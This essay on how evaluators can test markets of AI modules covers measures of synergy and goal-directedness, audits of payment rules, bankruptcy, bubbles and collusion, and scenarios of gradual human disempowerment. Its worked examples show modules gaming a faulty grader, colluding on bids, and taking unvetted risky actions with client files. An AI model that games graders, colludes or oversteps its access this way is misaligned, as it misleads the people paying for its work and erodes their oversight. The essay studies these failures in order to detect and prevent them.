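A single capable module could be responsible for a recovery in income. *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) tests whether a group's behaviour has structure that its members' individual behaviour lacks. In the main experiments, ten agents each guess a number, and the guesses must add up to a hidden target. The agents can't see one another's guesses and learn only whether the total was too high or too low. If they all respond in the same way, the total swings back and forth past the target, so they need to settle into different roles.

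Riedl looks for *synergy*, information that several parts provide together but none provides alone. Suppose two modules each display 0 or 1 at random, and the group's next result depends on whether the digits match. One digit tells an observer nothing about the result, but both digits settle it. One of Riedl's tests calculates

> S = I(V now; V later) − Σ I(X now; V later)

Here *V* is the group's total error, and each *X* is one agent's guess minus an equal share of the target. *I* is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. A positive *S* means the group's present state predicts its future better than the members' separate predictions added together.

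A highly uniform group can score badly. If ten identical modules always act alike and each provides one bit of information about the group's next state, *S* is 1 − 10 = −9. Riedl therefore adds tests on pairs and triplets of agents. He also compares the results with shuffled data to check whether the structure depends on stable roles or on the timing of the agents' responses.

With plain instructions, the groups showed synergy but little coordination towards the target. When Riedl gave each agent a persona, the agents settled into consistently different roles. He also had to tell them to think about what the others might do before their differences complemented one another in a way that served the target. An evaluator who finds synergy in a market should therefore still run the payment tests.

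Synergy in large groups is also hard to measure. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) argues for this kind of analysis but acknowledges that a full version is intractable for many parts. In its example of components inside a language model, researchers measure pairs. In the lease system, a pairwise test could miss an effect that needs the reader, solver and checker together.

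### Separating prices from shared weights

Modules may also act as one because they share the same weights (the numbers set by training), as all the modules in Economy of Minds do. If the payer announces a new rule in the task instructions, all the copies may interpret it alike and change their behavior together without any payment. Riedl's main experiments also used one model, GPT-4.1, for every agent. They had no market, and new prompts were enough to change how the agents coordinated.

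An easy first check is to take the modules out of the market and give each one the same choices separately. If they already agree nearly all the time, their agreement inside the market is weak evidence that prices cause it.

The evaluator can then reverse the payment rule in two runs. In the first, she leaves payments on and doesn't announce the change, so the modules can learn of it only through credits. In the second, she announces the change but switches payments off. If the system adapts only in the first run, prices and bankruptcies are probably responsible. If it adapts only in the second, the modules are responding to the announcement.

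She should repeat both runs with modules built on several different models, including the model that writes prompts for new modules. If the mixed market still adapts without an announcement, shared weights can't be the whole explanation. If it fails, she should test a market built from each model alone. A model whose market also fails may lack the necessary ability. If all the single-model markets succeed, their adaptation may depend on habits that copies of one model share, or modules in the mixed market may have trouble using one another's output.

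Models from different companies often learn from similar text, so they may agree even when their weights differ. Adding a few simple hand-written modules would make the test stricter.

The published experiments vary the model, but not in this way. Qi and colleagues repeated their mathematics test with Gemma-2-9B, and accuracy rose from 4.2% to 45.1%, compared with 44.3% for a single unrestricted copy. The original result is therefore less likely to have depended on Llama, but each population still used only one model. Zhang and Shang also ran separate GPT and DeepSeek economies. Removing the survival instruction reduced transfers by 2.5 per GPT economy and raised them by 5 per DeepSeek economy. With only two economies of each kind, the difference could easily be chance, but it shows why an evaluator should report each model's results as well as the average.

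### Whether the measures find goals in trivial systems

One objection is that measures like these will find goals everywhere, even in a stone lying still. MacDermott and colleagues partly agree, since any system that always acts the same way gets the maximum score for the goal of taking exactly those actions. They avoid the problem by measuring goals about results instead of actions. In the example above, the frozen market scores 0.37 for the goal of writing short answers under either rule, so only the combined score for earning payment shows that it hasn't adapted.

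Thermostats are harder to exclude. A thermostat that always chooses correctly between "on" and "off" scores 0.69 for keeping the room warm, well above the market's 0.37. A high score means that a goal predicts a particular set of choices well, but it is weak evidence of how sophisticated the system is. The rewired-furnace test separates a thermostat from a system that adapts, though a very simple device that learned from its mistakes could also pass.

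Rajcic and Søgaard argue that no such measure can be objective. In one example, every path leads a mouse into a black hole, so a mouse that wants to reach it behaves no differently from one that wanders at random. MEG gives both a score of 0 because no choice affects the result. A market whose payer accepted every answer would also score 0. A score of 0 is therefore evidence against a goal only if the system could have affected the result.

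A goal can be hard to distinguish from a slightly more specific one, such as wanting cheese from wanting this piece of cheese. In an experiment by MacDermott and colleagues, an agent on a grid received a reward for reaching any square in a large region, but it always headed for the nearest ones. Its goal-directedness score was 18.9 for the actual reward and 35.4 for a goal inferred from its behaviour. For a market, "earn credits from this law office" and "earn credits from anyone" predict the same choices until a second payer appears. An evaluator can separate these goals by adding a second payer, but she can't test every possible distinction.

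Their objection about groups applies directly to markets. The formula assumes one decision-maker whose surroundings don't respond strategically. Rajcic and Søgaard point out that models of several agents reasoning about one another quickly become too large to compute. Treating the whole market as one decision-maker avoids that calculation, but it assumes that the market behaves as one agent, which is the question at issue. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a score measures only how well a model fits a system. This seriously limits claims about what goals the system really has. It matters less to an evaluator who needs to predict what the system will do under a new payment rule, because she can check her prediction by changing the rule.

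Looking inside the modules may not show whether the market adapts its means to an end either. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, then trained classifiers to tell from the weights which task each network had learned. The classifiers did no better than chance. This is weak evidence about large language models, which have far more internal structure. But in Economy of Minds, training doesn't change the weights, so anything the market has learned must be in its prompts, bids and balances.

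## Checking whether the shared currency keeps modules in line

A system can adapt well to its payment rule while some of its modules earn credits by doing harm. *Markets and Computation* argued that letting modules manage their own resources makes sense only if prices lead them to decisions that serve the general interest. An evaluator therefore needs to know how strongly the market disciplines its modules and what behaviour it rewards.

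### What bankruptcy and competition guarantee

The best guarantee so far is a theorem about Economy of Minds. Take one recurring situation, such as a lease whose relevant clauses the reader has already picked out. Let *V\** be the average amount that the best module would earn by acting there, counting both the reward and the next module's bid. Let β be the highest bid among the modules that keep winning in that situation and never go bankrupt. Qi and colleagues prove that in the long run

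> V\* − ε ≤ β ≤ V\*

where ε is the most by which a newcomer's bid can exceed the highest rival bid. If the best module would earn 8 credits and ε is 0.5, the top surviving bid ends up between 7.5 and 8.

Bankruptcy limits how high a module can keep bidding. A module that bids 8.4 for work worth 8 loses 0.4 credits per win on average. Good luck can offset these losses for a while, but a module that starts with 20 credits runs out after about 50 wins.

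Competition from newcomers sets a lower limit on the top bid. Suppose the top surviving bid were stuck at 6. Sooner or later a newcomer arrives that can earn nearly 8. The rules make it bid at most 6.5, so it gains nearly 1.5 credits or more per win. Early bad luck could still bankrupt it, but it has some chance of surviving indefinitely. If such newcomers keep arriving, one eventually survives and the top bid rises. Baum's *Toward a Model of Mind as a Laissez-Faire Economy of Idiots* had made a similar claim about the Hayek machine, that a new module can enter only if its expected payoff is higher than that of its direct competitors.

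The theorem rests on three main assumptions:

- The situation keeps recurring.
- Payoffs in that situation are bounded and follow the same pattern over time.
- Whenever the top bid is too low, there is some chance that a nearly best module will enter.

The lease system could break any of the proof's assumptions. A question about an unusual foreign lease may come up only once, which is too rare for bankruptcy to remove modules that handle it badly. The solver's income is the checker's bid, so it changes whenever a new checker takes over. And if the system's prompt-writing model never writes a prompt to look for side letters, no module that finds them will enter. Newcomers also need some starting credits, because the proof doesn't guarantee that a newcomer with a balance of zero will survive.

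Another weakness in the proof of the upper limit is that it counts a module's income from one situation and leaves out what it earns elsewhere. Suppose a reader bids 2 credits for every document, earns 4 on each lease and earns 1 on each letter. If it handles equal numbers of both, it gains an average of 0.5 credits per job and survives, even though it overbids for letters. A letter specialist that could earn 1.5 would have to bid more than 2 to win, so it would go bankrupt. The market can correct this if a lease specialist first takes the leases away, leaving the original reader with only its losses. An evaluator should therefore calculate each module's gains separately for each kind of job.

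### When the payment rule accepts wrong answers

Suppose the law office replaces its lawyers with a grader, a program that releases 10 credits for each answer it accepts. The grader accepts 70% of an honest module's answers, so acting is worth 7 credits to that module. Another module exploits the grader's tendency to accept confident answers that cite a clause number. The grader accepts 90% of that module's answers, so acting is worth 9 credits to it.

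If ε is 0.5, the top surviving bid settles between 8.5 and 9. The honest module has to pay at least 8.5 to win, so it loses at least 1.5 credits each time. With 20 credits, it lasts about 13 wins. If it enters with a lower bid, it never wins, and rent uses up its balance.

The market disciplines modules exactly as the theorem predicts, but it rewards whatever the payment rule pays for instead of the correct dates the office wants. A more efficient market would remove the honest module more reliably. Removing that module looks like progress in the ledger, because the acceptance rate rises from 70% to 90% and no credits come from an unexpected source.

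Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, compare a reward to an incomplete contract, because designers can't write down everything they want from an AI system, just as two companies can't write a contract that covers every event. They also consider AI shoppers that misjudge what their owners want. The shoppers' mistakes don't distort prices if each buyer is small and the mistakes are independent and average out. But a grader is often the only buyer, and a weakness that modules can exploit produces mistakes in one direction, which don't average out. If the grader instead rejected a random tenth of the answers it would otherwise accept, the two modules would be worth 6.3 and 8.1, and their order wouldn't change. The evaluator should therefore look for patterns in the grader's errors as well as their overall rate.

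Qi and colleagues prove elsewhere that payment for final results is enough if the winner of every auction is the best available module or close to it. But they assume that the payment matches the task, so the theorem doesn't apply when the grader is faulty.

Competition can also remove the modules that would catch the fault. In the science test of Economy of Minds, one early success took ten turns, three of them by verifier modules, while a later one took three turns and used no verifier. The market still contained verifiers, but they were judged unnecessary using their wake-up prompts. Qi and colleagues explain that another module's prompt had acquired its own checks, and verifiers still took part in some later tasks. Skipping verifiers saves effort when the score is reliable. With the faulty grader, however, a verifier that blocked wrong answers that the grader accepts would reduce the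 credits coming in, so selection would work against it.

**Remedy: audit the payment rule.** The office can have a person recheck a random share of accepted answers. Suppose that out of 100 answers, the exploiting module gets 50 right ones and 40 wrong ones accepted, while all 70 of the honest module's accepted answers are right. For each wrong answer the audit finds, the module returns the 10 credits and pays a fine. The exploiter earns 2 credits more per answer than the honest module, so the audit removes its advantage only if

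> 0.4 × share rechecked × (10 + fine) > 2

| Share of accepted answers rechecked | Fine must exceed |
|---|---|
| 5% | 90 credits |
| 10% | 40 credits |
| 25% | 10 credits |
| 50% | 0 credits |

With a 10% audit and a fine of 60, exploiting the grader is worth 6.2 credits per answer. The honest module is now the best, and the top surviving bid settles between 6.5 and 7. The exploiter therefore loses at least 0.3 credits each time it wins, so the same mechanism now removes it.

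The audit helps only if the auditor is harder to fool than the grader. An auditor who also trusts confident answers that cite a clause number would repeat the grader's mistake. The exploiter must also have enough credits to pay the fine.

### When a module can't pay for the harm it causes

A module that holds only 8 credits loses the same amount whether it is fined 8 or 60. The economist Steven Shavell called this the *judgment-proof problem*, in which someone who can't pay for all the harm they might cause has too little reason to avoid it.

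Suppose a module with 8 credits can gain 5 by sending a client's file to an unvetted outside service. This has a 1% chance of causing harm worth 1,000 credits. The expected harm is 10 credits, twice the gain. But the module can't lose more than its balance, so its expected loss is only 0.08 credits.

Selection can favour this habit even if the module never calculates any of this. A module that always takes the risk has about a 60% chance of doing so 50 times without causing harm. By then it has gained 250 credits, and a market that copies its richest modules may have copied the habit too. The ledger shows only the module's success, because the harm falls on a client who has no account in the market. The evaluator therefore needs a separate record of incidents to compare with the balances of the modules involved.

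One remedy is to require the module to deposit credits that it would lose if it caused harm. A deposit of more than 500 credits would make this act unprofitable, because a 1% chance of losing 500 credits cancels the gain of 5. To discourage every act whose expected harm exceeds its gain, the deposit would have to cover the full 1,000. If investigators can trace only a quarter of such harms to the right module, discouraging this act alone would require a deposit of more than 2,000.

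Few modules could afford a large deposit when each job pays 10 credits. Requiring one would also keep out good newcomers, which the market needs to keep its bids accurate. The operator or the module's creator could instead supply the deposit and bear the loss. The Hayek machine has a small version of this arrangement. Once the system has earned a reward, creators give each new module a starting balance equal to the largest reward so far, but that money covers the module's bad bids, not harm to outsiders.

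Hadfield and Koh discuss a legal version of the same problem. If the law treated AI agents as persons who could be sued, the agents would need assets in their own names that a court could seize.

The operator can also prevent some harms directly. *Markets and Computation* points out that a computer system can make it impossible to break a rule, while a legal system can only punish violations. The lease system could block access to unvetted services, or require a person's approval for any act whose possible harm exceeds the module's deposit. These measures work only for harms the operator can foresee.

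### When modules earn credits without adding value

A module may also profit at the other modules' expense. Baum's property rules prevent this by giving everything an owner and making every trade voluntary.

Suppose the lease system shared the office's 10 credits equally among the modules that worked on an answer. Three modules get 80% of their answers accepted, so they earn 8 credits per job on average. A fourth module joins in, and its confusing additions cut the acceptance rate to 60%. The four modules now share 6 credits, or 1.5 each. The newcomer gains 1.5 credits per job while the system loses 2. Baum and Durdanovic compare this to the tragedy of the commons, in which people ruin a shared resource because each keeps the full benefit of using it and bears only part of the harm.

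Under Baum's rules, the fourth module would have to buy the job before changing it. If the current owner could earn 8 credits from the job, the fourth module would have to pay at least 8 for a job worth only 6 after its changes. The owner can always keep the job by making the highest bid, which costs it nothing because it pays itself.

Baum's money rule requires buyers to pay exactly what sellers receive, so that modules can't profit from credits created inside the market. An evaluator can check the rule by adding up all the balances and comparing any change with the credits that entered and left the system. Credits leaving too fast also caused problems in Baum and Durdanovic's experiments, where the economy collapsed into essentially random modules.

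Starting balances are an easily overlooked source of new credits. Suppose the operator gives each new checker 20 credits from outside the market. A useless checker enters, buys two jobs from the solver at 8.1 each, and earns nothing from the office. The solver has received 16.2 credits from the operator's grant, not from accepted answers. If such checkers kept arriving, a bad solver could stay solvent on their starting balances. Economy of Minds undoes some of these gains by resetting the surviving modules' balances when a module goes bankrupt during a task, but this doesn't reverse payments from earlier tasks.

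One remedy is to take a new module's starting balance from its creator, as in the Hayek machine. The evaluator should also trace how much of each module's income originally came from the payer and how much came from newcomers that later failed.

Even these rules have limits. Emergent Epistemology Salon's *Manifesto for an Evolutionary Economics of Intelligence* (2007), a reading group post, reproduces an abstract in which Baum claims a result analogous to the first theorem of welfare economics. Under that theorem, ideal competition leads to an outcome where nobody can be made better off without making someone else worse off. But "better off" is defined by the preferences that buyers act on in the market. If the law office acts only through a faulty grader, the market can meet the grader's criteria perfectly and still give the office wrong dates.

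Hadfield and Koh describe a more extreme failure in a model by Ely and Szentes, where machines can produce either goods for people or more machines. Some machines are mutants that multiply faster than ordinary ones, and the market can't perfectly distinguish the two. In every stable outcome, the mutants take over and human consumption falls to zero. In a market of modules, a warning sign would be that computing use and trade between modules grow while the amount of useful work the payer receives does not.

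### When bids chase resale prices

Modules that can change their bids may start buying work to resell at a higher price. Suppose the office will pay at most 10 credits for an answer. One module buys a draft for 9, makes a trivial edit and sells it for 10. The second module sells it for 11 to a third, which tries to resell it for 12. If no buyer appears, the third module can submit the answer to the office for at most 10, losing at least 1 credit. The trades have moved credits from the last buyer to modules that added nothing, even though no credits were created.

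This is a speculative bubble. In the lease system, any bid above 10 must be part of one, because the office never pays more than that. Smaller bubbles are harder to spot, but the evaluator can look for them by comparing the average bid for the last step with what the office pays on average afterwards. If checkers bid 8 on average but bring in only 7, they are paying too much.

*Price Bubbles in an Auction-Mediated Robot Market* (1998) makes a similar comparison in a simulated market. Its traders produce and consume goods, so production and consumption balance at one price. The study defines a bubble as a departure from that price. It also cites growing evidence that differences among traders can cause large price movements without any outside shock.

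As a remedy, the operator can cap bids at the largest possible payment or limit how often modules can resell a job without improving it. Another option is a circuit breaker, which pauses trading after a sudden price change. The robot-market study also tested circuit breakers but described its results as preliminary.

Economy of Minds fixes each module's bid when the module enters. Qi and colleagues note that Baum had seen adaptive bids produce inflationary bubbles. Fixed bids can't rise with the market price, but newcomers can still push that price up for a while. If the best module can earn 8 credits and the top bid is already 8, five newcomers that each bid 0.1 credits above the current top bid would raise it to 8.5. The last newcomer would lose about 0.5 credits per win, so if it started with 20 credits, it could keep the price too high for about 40 wins. The theorem's upper limit doesn't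 rule this out, because it covers only modules that never go bankrupt.

### When modules form a coalition

Bankruptcy is a weaker threat to modules that support one another. If a coalition acts for its members' joint balance, one member can lose credits as long as another gains them. Apart from rent, Qi and colleagues calculate the change in the joint balance as

> rewards to members + outsiders' payments to members − members' payments to outsiders − members' payments to the house

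Payments between members of a coalition cancel out, so the coalition can't survive only by passing credits around. Qi and colleagues prove that if every group of members that might survive loses credits in its dealings with outsiders, all the coalition's members eventually go bankrupt.

The condition has to cover every such group because a coalition can become profitable by losing a member. Suppose one module loses 3 credits per job and two others gain 2 between them, so the three together lose 1. Once the losing module goes bankrupt, the other two make a profit. Qi and colleagues accept that a coalition whose outside income at least covers its costs may survive and could even become a monopoly.

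Such a coalition can still damage the system. Suppose two solvers compete for the reader's excerpts, and either can sell its finished work for 8 credits. Competition pushes the winning bid up to 7.5, so the winner gains 0.5. If the solvers instead agree to take turns bidding 3, their joint gain rises to 5 credits per job, and the reader's income falls from 7.5 to 3. After paying the house 2 credits, the reader has 1 left for rent. A careful reader that needs more computing might go bankrupt, and a cheaper, less careful one could take its place. The office would still pay the same price for an accepted answer.

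With 15 modules there are only 32,767 possible groups, so a computer can calculate each group's outside income. Positive outside income doesn't prove collusion, because honest groups that do useful work also earn credits from outside. Rivals regularly taking turns winning and winning bids far below the price at which the winner resells its work are stronger signs. The evaluator can then test the market by adding a solver with similar abilities that bids 3.5. If the new solver wins the work and makes large profits, the original solvers had been bidding well below what the excerpts were worth to them.

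Economy of Minds does something similar whenever a new module enters. A new solver would have to bid slightly more than 3, so it would win the work and earn nearly 5 credits per job. The original solvers couldn't respond, because their bids are fixed. They could avoid competing with each other if their wake-up prompts kept each from waking for the other's jobs, but a newcomer that woke for both kinds of job would compete with both of them.

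One remedy is to limit transfers. If credits can move only as payment for a winning bid, coalition members can't openly pay a rival to stay out of an auction. They could still hide a payment inside a trade, for example by bidding 9 credits for work worth 5, so the evaluator should look for pairs of modules that repeatedly overpay each other. Strict limits also block the side payments that would let modules accept offers that benefit them all. An operator may prefer to allow small transfers and record them.

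### Experiments on collusion without an agreement

Modules may hold prices down without agreeing to. Calvano and co-authors found in 2020 that independent pricing programs could learn to charge above competitive prices when they set prices repeatedly. Fish and co-authors reported similar behaviour among language-model sellers in 2024. Hadfield and Koh also cite evidence from German petrol stations, where algorithmic pricing arrived in 2017.

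The two solvers show how repeated auctions can support such behaviour without any messages between them. If both bid 3 and each wins half the jobs, each gains 2.5 credits per job on average. If one raises its bid to 3.1, it wins the next job and gains 4.9, which is 2.4 more than usual. But if the other responds by bidding the price up to 7.5, each solver's average gain falls to 0.25 per job. After two jobs at that price, the first solver has lost 4.5 credits compared with its usual gains, which is more than the 2.4 it gained by raising its bid.

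Some researchers think that collusion among learning programs comes from poor learning rather than from such threats. Hadfield and Koh describe work by Abada and Lambin, who suggest that the programs don't try enough alternatives. A solver that never bids above 3 can't discover that a slightly higher bid would win more jobs. When the programs were forced to explore, prices moved towards the competitive level. In simulations of financial trading, Dou, Goldstein and Ji found that random losses could teach programs to avoid aggressive trades, even when those trades would have paid off later.

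To test which explanation fits her system, an evaluator can have a test module outbid the solvers for a few jobs and then leave. If the solvers raise their bids in response and later return to 3, they may be deterring competition. She could then set fixed bids for them or hide who won each auction. If they don't respond, they may never have learned that higher bids would be profitable, and the operator should introduce more newcomers or force the existing modules to experiment with their bids.

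Results from 2025 suggest that language models could be better at some kinds of collusion than others. Hadfield and Koh report that Akata and colleagues had models play two repeated games. The models cooperated in the *prisoner's dilemma*, where both players do well if they cooperate but each is tempted to take advantage of the other. They failed to coordinate in the *Battle of the Sexes*, where both players want to make the same choice but each prefers a different one. Taking turns at a low bid resembles the first game, and agreeing on who gets the larger share resembles the second. But neither game is an auction, and Hadfield and Koh warn that findings about one generation of models may not hold for the next.

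The language-model agents in Zhang and Shang's 2026 economies sent energy to members that were running low, though Zhang and Shang didn't test pricing. A coalition would need to give the same kind of help to keep a member that loses credits from going bankrupt.

Modules that can read one another's prompts may be able to collude without repeated auctions. Hadfield and Koh cite Tennenholtz, who showed that programs able to read each other's code can cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma played only once. In the lease system, a solver's prompt could contain an instruction to bid low only if the rival's prompt contains the same instruction. Fixed bids wouldn't prevent this if the system set them after the solvers had read each other's prompts. Keeping prompts private would make collusion harder, but it would also hinder modules from agreeing on useful contracts.

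### Whether one module can take over

A single module might also take over the market if it can do the work of all the others. In the finance test in Economy of Minds, the generalist had every tool but did not displace the specialists.

The modules' prompts suggest a reason. The generalist's first prompt explained how to use the tools and told it to search before answering. Later versions added broad instructions to cover every year in the question, use consistent accounting definitions and compare sources. The specialist that searched company filings learned instead to avoid a few common mistakes, such as using the wrong fiscal year or confusing a company's total with the figure for one division. Qi and colleagues conclude that the generalist became careful in all its work but not especially good at any one job.

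That explanation is plausible, but the experiment didn't test it separately. Whatever its prompt contains, a new specialist outbids the other modules that wake in its first auction, so winning that auction doesn't show that it is more precise. The prompt can affect only whether the specialist later earns enough to survive.

The result is also only weak evidence that the market can resist a monopoly. A single module with all the tools did worse than the trained market on the same finance tasks, so it was probably not the best module available, and ordinary competition should have kept it from taking over.

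A harder test would give one module something that its rivals can't copy. Suppose only one checker can submit answers to the law office. It could buy finished work for 1 credit instead of 8 and still collect 10 for each accepted answer. Solvers that did careful but expensive work might then disappear. Newcomers couldn't correct this unless they could submit answers too. The evaluator can look in the ledger for steps where only one module bids, then ask the operator to give a second module the same access and see whether the price rises.

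## Looking for a goal that nobody set

A module that fools a grader is still earning credits, so the payment rule explains its behaviour. Some writers on companies and economies go further and claim that a large system of trade can push steadily towards a goal that none of its members, owners or customers chose. If a market of modules did this, fixing the payment rule might not fix the system.

### Corporations as slow AIs

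Two science fiction writers made versions of this claim in December 2017. Chiang (2017), in *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear*, started from Elon Musk's example of an AI that is told to pick strawberries and covers the Earth with strawberry fields. Chiang found it odd that such a clever machine would lack *insight*, the ability to step back and ask whether its plan is a good idea. He argued that corporations already lack it. The people who run them may have it, but capitalism doesn't reward them for using it.

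In *Dude, you broke the Future!*, a talk to a hackers' congress, Stross called corporations "very old, very slow" AIs. A company's overt goal might be to make cars or beer, but all companies share an implicit goal of generating revenue, because a company without revenue goes bust or is bought by a bigger one. Stross compared employees to the cells of a body, which can be replaced one by one. Even a chief executive who damages the company can be replaced, so the goal outlasts the people who work towards it.

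*Ted Chiang gets a ton of economics wrong* (2017), an economist's reply on Digitopoly, responds to one of Chiang's examples. Chiang had said that Facebook offers no paid, ad-free version because its goal is to show ads. According to the reply, Facebook presumably believes that users wouldn't pay more than advertisers do, so it is a company that has found a balance rather than a machine obsessed with advertising. This is a good answer to Chiang, but it doesn't refute Stross's claim, because a company that would drop its ads for a more profitable product is treating them as a means to revenue.

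But profit is a poor example of a goal that nobody set, because investors usually buy shares to get it. Stross's account of the car industry is a better example. Cars need petrol stations, roads, insurance and laws against jaywalking. The companies involved all gain from more driving, though none of them set out to build cities around cars. Stross described the result as an "ecosystem" that kills about one and a quarter million people a year.

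The comparison can't settle much by itself. Both writers also suggested that technology billionaires fear AI because they see their own companies in it. Slate Star Codex's *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018) objected that nobody concludes there will never be fusion power just because fusion power plants would resemble stars. The same caution applies in the other direction, since a market of modules may resemble a company without sharing its faults.

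### Where companies fall short of a single optimiser

Soares's colleague Eliezer Yudkowsky argues against the comparison in *Corporations vs. superintelligences*, an entry on the reference site Arbital. He grants that companies far outperform individuals on work that many people can do in parallel. Boeing, for example, can design a much better airliner than any one of its engineers. But he thinks corporate strategy is more like the board game Go, where extra players add little. If a company the size of Microsoft had entered a Go match in 2010, it would probably have played only slightly better than its best player.

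Yudkowsky adds that companies don't pursue their supposed goals consistently. An executive may reject a profitable plan because she could face legal action, and there are limits to what employees will do to keep the company alive. Companies also operate among rivals, governments and trading partners whose people think as fast as theirs do. AISafety.info likewise calls corporations superintelligent only in a limited sense. They come closest to collective superintelligence, one of three kinds that the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguishes (the others are speed and quality), but he reserves the term for systems much more powerful than any human group today.

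Many of these limits exist because companies consist of people, so they may be weaker in a market of modules.

| Limit on companies | In a market of modules |
|---|---|
| Members pull in different directions | Copies of one model may share habits and preferences, though their prompts and balances differ |
| The company thinks no faster than its staff | The market thinks no faster than its modules, but may act much faster than its supervisors |
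| The company can't redesign the minds it consists of | The operator can install a better model, and Economy of Minds already rewrites prompts |
| Staff would refuse to do some things | Modules refuse only what their training or instructions lead them to refuse |
| Rivals, courts and public opinion restrain it | The operator largely decides which outside pressures reach the modules |

A market of modules could therefore come closer to being a single optimiser than any company does. But the payer or the operator might still have set its goal.

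### Processes that carry on whoever runs them

Stross's car example doesn't require any company to be a consistent optimiser. Critch (2021), in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, develops this kind of case with the idea of a *robust agent-agnostic process*, which tends to run its course regardless of which agents carry out which steps. One of his examples is a group walking to a restaurant. If one walker gets distracted, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. Different people lead at different times. It can even be easier to talk the whole group out of going than to talk one member out of it.

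Critch's main example is a set of stories about a "production web". Companies adopt software that manages their staff, and those that don't adopt it fall behind. The most automated companies begin to trade mainly with one another, people lose track of what the companies are doing, and eventually production uses up resources that humans need to survive. In one version the software replaces managers first, in another it replaces engineers first, and in a third banks automate themselves to keep up rather than lose the companies' business. All the versions end the same way because competitive pressure to produce favours whoever is faster. He describes this pressure as a control loop.

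Thomas Krendl Gilbert (tkgilbert online), who contributed to the idea, says roles and market structure explain such outcomes better than the choices of particular firms do. An investigator would ask whether monopolies or unions exist and how regulation works.

Critch declines to call these processes agents because he thinks the label would confuse more than it helps, but he offers an informal definition for readers who want one. A process that runs on several agents is itself an agent if its boundary cuts across theirs and it tends to keep working when someone interferes with the part that runs on one of them. This standard is fairly easy to meet, since a market that replaces a deleted reader module would probably qualify.

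Critics of the production web objected that competition may force every company to invest heavily, but it doesn't determine what anyone does with the proceeds. If a company's software served its shareholders, it would at some point pay them, or at least warn them that the drinking water was running out. Software that kept producing for the sake of production would be misaligned, and an auditor could find the fault in that one company.

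One answer is that competition can stop companies from correcting small faults. Suppose a board meets its automated chief executive every week to correct its course. The meetings slow the company down, so the board holds fewer of them, and rival boards do the same. Every board would prefer that they all kept meeting, but none can make the others do so. If each decision leaves the company 99.99% as faithful to its board's wishes as it was before, the company is about 90% as faithful after 1,000 decisions and 37% after 10,000. This assumes that the errors all add up in one direction, which independent mistakes wouldn't do.

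The production web is a thought experiment, so it is evidence that such an outcome is conceivable, not that it is likely. It gives a reason to watch the steps that slow a job down in a market of modules. A check that the payer values may disappear because each module does better without it, even if no module has the goal of removing it.

### Losing the need for people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) apply similar reasoning to whole societies in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They argue that large systems keep working for people partly through explicit control, such as voting and consumer choice, and partly through an implicit alignment that exists because the systems need human participation. For example, an economy that runs on human labour has to keep its workers fed and trained. If AI replaces that labour, the economy no longer needs to support workers, and people with less income also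 have less influence as consumers. The economy could then keep growing while less of the growth met human needs.

*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use language models, suggests that the change could begin earlier, when people working alone compete with teams of people and AI assistants. If those teams are more efficient but their work systematically expresses different values, important work could drift away from human values before any fully autonomous system competes for it. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they all assume uninterrupted technological progress.

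Both kinds of influence have counterparts in the lease system. The payment rule is the law office's explicit control. The office also has implicit influence as long as the modules need its credits to survive. Suppose other automated systems start buying the reader's excerpts, until the office supplies only 10% of the credits the modules earn. The office could then change its payment rule, or leave, with little effect on which modules survive.

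An evaluator can measure this dependence by tracing what share of the credits comes from people or organisations that people control. A falling share shows that the people who might want to correct the system are losing their means of doing so, though it doesn't show that the system has a goal of its own.

### Who keeps what is left over

Stross extends his argument from companies to industries, but economists have a reason to treat the two differently. A company has a *residual claimant*, the party that keeps what is left after the company has paid everyone else. This is usually its shareholders, who under certain conditions all want the same thing from the company.

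Suppose Ana and Ben each own half of a company that must choose between earning 100 now and earning 115 in a year. Ana wants to spend now and Ben wants to save. If both can borrow and lend at 10%, the later payment is worth about 104.5 today, so they both prefer it. Ana can borrow about 52.3 against her half and repay 57.5 a year later, which gives her more to spend now than the 50 she would have received from the earlier payment. The owners can disagree about when to spend and still agree that the company should maximise its market value.

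Economists call this simple case the Fisher separation theorem. With complete markets, the same reasoning covers disagreements about risk. The reasoning also requires that the company is too small to affect market prices and that its owners care only about the income it brings them.

Agreement can break down if any of these conditions fails. Without a loan market, Ana would vote for 100 now and Ben for 115 later. If Ana lives next to the factory, she may oppose a profitable plan that fills her street with smoke. The theorem also covers only what the owners want the company to do. Even when they agree, their managers may pursue something else, as in Yudkowsky's example of the cautious executive.

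An economy has no residual claimant. Workers keep their wages and each company's owners keep its profits, but nobody collects what is left over from the economy as a whole. Ana and Ben could also agree because they valued the company's plans at prices set outside it. An economy's own trades help to set its prices, so its members have no independent prices by which they could all rank its possible futures. This fits the basket test, in which the system's choices changed with how credits were divided among its modules.

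Whether a particular system is more like a company or an economy depends largely on its accounts.

| Question | More like a company | More like an economy |
|---|---|---|
| Who can withdraw a module's balance? | One owner | Nobody but the module |
| Who bears a module's losses? | A common account | The module, until it goes bankrupt |
| Can anyone subsidise a useful module that loses credits? | Yes, from the profits of the others | Only a module or outsider that chooses to |
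| Where do prices come from? | Mostly from outside the system | Mostly from the modules' own bids |

The lease system resembles a small economy if its modules keep their gains. If the operator instead collects every balance above 20 credits at the end of each month, she becomes the residual claimant, and the system is more like a company with one owner.

The Hayek machine falls in between, because each module typically pays about a tenth of its profits to its creator. If the creator passes on a tenth of that income, its own creator receives about 1% of the original module's profits. Claims on profit follow family lines, so even if one family's modules came to own nearly everything, no single member would collect most of the profit.

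A company-like system may well pursue the wrong goal, but its owner is the obvious place to look for that goal, because the owner benefits from the surplus and can change the rules. The idea of a goal that nobody set is more relevant to economy-like systems, where an evaluator can't find the goal by asking the owner because nobody owns the whole system.

### Services without a shared goal

Eric Drexler, who co-wrote the agoric papers of 1988, later argued that AI could become extremely capable without any system-wide goal. His report *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) describes *comprehensive AI services*, a large and growing collection of systems that each do a bounded task with limited time and resources. A translation service, for example, translates a document and then stops. Designing new services is also a service, so the collection could eventually cover almost any task, including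 AI research, without any one system making plans for the world.

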